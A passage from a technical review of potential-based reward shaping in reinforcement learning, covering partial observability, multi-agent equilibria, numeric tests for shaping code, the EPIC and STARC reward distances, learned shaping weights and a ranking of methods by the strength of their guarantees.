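The guarantee also depends on which policies the agent can follow. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping preserves the ranking even among policies that use only what the agent sees, but the best of these may be far from the intended behaviour. For example, if an agent has no memory and cannot see whether the goal is to the left or right of a junction, its best policy may be to guess.

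A potential computed from the full map varies between states that look the same to the agent. Devlin describes a potential that depends on the observation instead of the state. The shaping rewards still telescope, and all actions lose the same amount across all states that look the same to the agent. But such a potential cannot convey anything the agent does not see, such as an opening in the lava outside its field of view.

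Another option is to define the potential over the agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee then applies to a process whose state includes these beliefs, and the main danger is that the beliefs are overconfident.

### Several learners

When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011 by fixing the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent task, in which shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, the potential of the first state. Its best response therefore stays the same, and the argument applies to each agent in turn.

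The proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach. Each agent's environment changes as the others learn, so the usual guarantee that Q-learning finds the optimum no longer applies. Shaping changes what the agents explore, which can lead them to a different equilibrium.

Devlin demonstrates this with a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Playing safe and coordinating on the risky branch are both equilibria, but failing to coordinate is not. Devlin repeated each setting 100 times.

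| Potential | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Coordination in less than 10 per cent of cases |
| Favours coordination | Coordination much more often |
| Favours the −10 outcome | Coordination more often still |
| Favours the safe branch | Always the safe branch |

As the theorem predicts, the agents never settled on the −10 outcome. The potential that favoured this outcome produced the best results because it drew the agents to the risky branch, where they discovered how to coordinate. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a potential expresses the right knowledge. A developer who wants a particular equilibrium has to count how often the agents reach it over many runs.

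### Checking the shaping rewards

Discounted shaping rewards telescope, so their sum over each test episode provides an exact test of the program. The sum uses the logged rewards before any rescaling. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the sum should equal −Φ(first state). If a time limit ends it after n steps, the sum should equal γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The table shows what some common errors would produce in the original corridor with γ = 0.95, where d is the distance to the goal.

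| Error | Test episode | Correct sum | Logged sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount factor in the formula | Straight to the goal, Φ = −d/30 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Potential of 1 at the goal | Straight to the goal, Φ = 1 − d/30 elsewhere | 0 | 0.21 |
| Potential of 0 at the time limit | Cut off in cell 10 after 10 steps, Φ = −d/30 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Potential of 0 at the time limit | Cut off in cell 10 after 100 steps, Φ = −d/30 | 0.996 | 1 |

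The last error is very small in a long episode, so time limits need a separate test with short episodes. Each kind of terminal state also needs its own test. With Φ = −d/30, the potential is already zero at the goal, so a program that omits the terminal rule would pass the test at the goal and fail only at a state such as lava.

This test would have exposed the subgoal-switch error in the progress-scoring method, where the sum in the wall-and-exit example is 0.9 instead of 0. It would not have exposed the error in the refuted advice method, because that method's shaping rewards telescope correctly. If a potential depends on actions, the developer must also check that the agent adds the current potential back when it chooses an action.

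Running new episodes does not check the shaping rewards that the learner receives from a replay buffer. To check those, the program can store the potential's version number with each transition, then sample transitions at random and recompute their shaping rewards. Both potential values in each reward must come from the versions that the chosen method requires.

Even with correct pairing, revising the potential changes the values the agent has to learn. To check whether this hurts performance, a developer can freeze the potential partway through training, as Bahrpeyma suggests, and compare the result with a run in which the revisions continue.

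### Checking what the agent learns

The next check is to evaluate the agent on the task reward alone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* partly automates this check with a rule that raises an alarm if the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent. The rule produced false alarms in some environments, and it does not suit walking and running tasks, which have no clear criterion for success.

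It would also give wrong results for many valid potentials. In the corridor with Φ = −d/30, an agent that never reaches the goal has a shaped return of 1. Adding Φ(first state) to the discounted return removes this offset.

Testing a potential with one learner and one setting may not be enough. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents performed on the true measure. The rankings for discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. These rewards were not potential-based, so the evidence is indirect.

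None of this reveals an error in the task reward. For the robot at the checkpoint, the developer needs an independent measure, such as the number of parcels delivered, or a person's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a metric that compares a person's preferences between behaviours with those implied by a reward function. A person would prefer the robot that delivers its parcel, but the task reward ranks the robot that stops higher, at 0.98 against 0.27. The developer could discover this mismatch before training anything. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they want.

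Training with a deliberately wrong potential, like the reversed labels in the door-opening task, tests whether shaping preserves the optimal policy in practice. If the agent eventually reaches the same task return as it does without shaping, that is evidence that the implementation is correct. If it does not, the cause may be an implementation error or slow learning.

Value iteration on a small version of the task can settle whether shaping changes the optimal policies, which should be identical with and without it. The test potentials should include large positive and negative values, especially at terminal states and subgoal changes, because small values can hide an error. Even a potential that passes all these checks can increase deaths during training.

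### Comparing reward functions without training

Generated reward code often mixes the task reward with extra terms, so there may be no separate potential to log. Training an agent on the code and watching it can also miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

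They propose a distance between reward functions called EPIC, which ignores potential-based differences. It first converts each reward function R into a canonical form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Suppose R includes a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential. The shaping reward contributes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term and γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m) to the other three terms, in order. These contributions sum to zero, so the canonical form is the same for every potential.

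EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the distance.

When auditing shaping, it is even more useful to check the canonical form of the extra reward alone, which should be zero for every transition. The table compares two extra rewards in a world with two states, x and y, where γ = 0.9 and both states are weighted equally in the average. The first is a bonus of 1 for moving from x to y, and the second is potential-based shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 1.

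| Transition | Bonus | Canonical form of the bonus | Shaping reward | Canonical form of the shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| x to y | 1 | 0.275 | 0.9 | 0 |
| y to x | 0 | 0.225 | −1 | 0 |
| y to y | 0 | −0.225 | −0.1 | 0 |

An audit program could subtract the task reward from the generated code's output and run this calculation on what remains. A nonzero result would mean that the 1999 theorem does not cover the code, though the code might still be harmless in that task.

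The EPIC test assumes that episodes never end, so a potential of 2 at a terminal state passes even though it can change the best policy. The test also requires a reward that depends only on the current transition. The code in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* has a memory that lasts for the whole episode, which lets it give one-time bonuses, so the state would have to include that memory for the test to apply.

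A small but nonzero distance is harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent trained to optimality on one reward function loses at most

16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × distance

in return under the other. ‖R‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those the agents encounter. With γ = 0.99, ‖R‖ = 1 and K = 1, a distance of 0.001 still permits a loss of 1.6.

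*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound. Roughly, this means that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, suppose two reward functions both add or subtract 100 on the same coin toss, whatever the agent does. One also gives 1 for action a and −1 for action b, and the other does the opposite. The best action under one is the worst under the other, but their EPIC distance is only 0.01 because the coin toss makes them almost perfectly correlated.

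Two other papers address the choice of transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) considers cases where few of the possible transitions are available. These problems matter less for the audit if the code can compute a meaningful reward for any pair of states.

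### Learning how far to trust the shaping

A program can also measure the effect of shaping during training and adjust it, instead of checking it beforehand. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Hu and colleagues (2020) that multiplies the shaping reward by learned weights. The agent learns a policy from the weighted reward, and the program estimates how changing the weights would affect that policy's task return, then adjusts them to increase it. Hu and colleagues report that their algorithms exploited helpful shaping, ignored harmful shaping and turned some unhelpful shaping into useful guidance.

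Gupta and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied rough value estimates, extended the optimisation from the weights to the reward function itself. They also found tasks in which potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance.

The main drawback is that the second optimisation takes a lot of computation, because the program has to differentiate through the learning process or approximate the result. Random variation between training runs can also obscure the effect of a change in the weights.

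Neither method comes with a proof that it preserves the optimal policy. Even if the original shaping is potential-based, giving each state its own weight can change which policy is optimal. In the corridor with Φ = −d/30, suppose the weight is 5 in cell 28 and 0 in cell 29. The shaping reward is then 0.175 for a step from 28 to 29 and 0 for the step back. From cell 28, moving back and forth forever has a value of 1.79, while going to the goal has a value of 1.125.

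The upper level should eventually detect the loop because the task return falls to zero, but detection depends on its estimates. Putting the weight inside the potential, as with a fading potential, would restore the correct form. The upper level would still keep the robot at the checkpoint, because it measures success by the task reward.

### Proved, claimed and observed

Bahrpeyma ranks methods by the strongest guarantee that has survived scrutiny. The table applies the ranking to methods from earlier sections.

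| Class | Basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof that shaping preserves the optimum exactly | Fixed potentials, values from a coarser grid, the agent's own value estimate, ADOPS |
| 2 | Proof that the agent recovers the exact optimum in the limit | PIES, in which advice fades out |
| 3 | Another formal result, such as an approximate guarantee | Bounded potentials that never fall |
| 4 | No such proof, but selection by measured performance | The methods of Hu and Gupta, Eureka, Text2Reward |
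| 5 | Mainly experiments | Unconverted exploration bonuses, potentials from language-model plans |

The review marks some entries in the first class as claimed but unverified, including the potentials learned from a vision model's preferences. The refuted advice method drops from the first class to the fifth. Some methods, such as PIES and Eureka, are rated against their own criteria because they do not add a shaping reward to the task reward.

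None of the methods that revise an additive shaping reward both selects that reward by measured return and preserves the exact optimum. Bahrpeyma presents this as a pattern in the selected literature, not as proof that the two properties are incompatible.

A method is placed in the first class for its mathematical form, which a particular program may not follow exactly. The coarse-grid method is in this class, although its published algorithm does not exactly match the versions of its potential. The attention-based method for language models also receives the top rating, under its own criterion, although its potential depends on words the model has not yet written.
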